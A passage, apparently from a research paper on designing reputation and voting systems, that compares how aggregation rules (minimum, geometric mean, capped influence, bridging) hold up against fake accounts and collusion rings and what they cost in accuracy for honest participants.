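|---|---|---|---|
| Five generated papers | +3.1 | −21.9 | −10.4 |
| 100 endorsements from false accounts | −61.8 | −19.0 | +34.3 |
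| 100 endorsements from a collusion ring | −61.7 | −42.7 | −11.8 |

The minimum sharply lowered the attacker's rank in both large attacks. Under the ordinary mean, using false accounts raised the attacker's rank, but the collusion ring still lost rank, so the minimum wasn't needed to make colluding unattractive in this case. The geometric mean lowered the attacker's rank in every attack tested, including the small one that succeeded under the minimum. The paper therefore doesn't claim that the minimum is better than the geometric mean.

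This protection makes the ranking of honest researchers less accurate. The correlation between their rank and their true quality was 0.51 under the minimum, compared with 0.57 under the geometric mean and 0.62 under the ordinary mean. Honest researchers with unusual habits, such as reading very fast or having an audience mostly within their own field, were also more likely to look suspicious. About 9.5% of them lost at least ten points of rank because of a warning signal, compared with 3.5% of typical researchers.

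Large coalitions are also hard to detect, because some of these warning signals flag only the most unusual 2% of accounts. A coalition that makes up 10% of the population changes what counts as unusual, so these signals miss most of its members. Fixed thresholds would catch more of them but would also flag more honest people. The system is only a design, so there is no evidence yet of how real participants would respond to it.

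### Two rules applied to one contested edge

The contested wisdom edge from the earlier example allows a direct comparison between capped influence and bridging. Of its 15 honest voters, six see a gain in wisdom, three see a loss, three see an unrelated concern, and three are unsure. Under a simple majority rule, four colluders can create the edge.

Under the capped rule, a gain counts as 1, an unrelated concern as 0 and a loss as −1, and unsure voters don't count. The organiser sets $L$ to 0.1 and accepts edges that score above 0.5. The honest score is 0, because the six people who see a gain are balanced by the six who see a loss or an unrelated concern. Each colluder adds 0.1, so the coalition needs six people to get an edge accepted.

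For bridging, suppose the 15 voters belong to two camps. Four of the eight people in camp A see a gain, as do two of the seven in camp B. If the organiser leaves out the penalty for large values and fits a line to the two camps at opposite ends of a scale, the line's height at the midpoint is the average of the two camps' support. Here that is the average of 50% and 29%, or about 39%, so the organiser rejects the edge because it is not above the 50% threshold.

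If the colluders belong to camp A and the organiser knows it, they need seven people. This raises support in camp A to 11 out of 15, or 73%, which brings the average to just over 50%. But if they pose as members of camp B, four are enough, and bridging gives no more protection than a simple majority.

A stricter kind of bridging requires a majority in each camp, which in effect scores an edge by its weakest signal. The table also shows how many people it takes to block a different edge, one that all 15 honest voters support.

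| Rule | Create the contested edge | Create it from camp A only | Block the supported edge | Block it from camp A only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 4 | 4 | 15 | 15 |
| Capped influence | 6 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Average of the two camps | 4 | 7 | 15 | Impossible |
| Majority in each camp | 5 | Impossible | 7 | 8 |

Requiring a majority in each camp prevents camp A from creating the edge alone, but it roughly halves the number of people needed to block an edge, compared with a simple majority. Averaging the camps protects against both attacks when the organiser knows everyone's camp, but fails against both when colluders can choose which camp they appear to belong to.

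The capped rule doesn't require knowing anyone's camp. Lowering $L$ to 0.05 would raise the number of colluders needed to create the contested edge from 6 to 11. But an edge with 10 votes would then fail even if all 10 voters honestly saw a gain. The trial averaged at most 15 votes per edge, so many edges probably had 10 or fewer.
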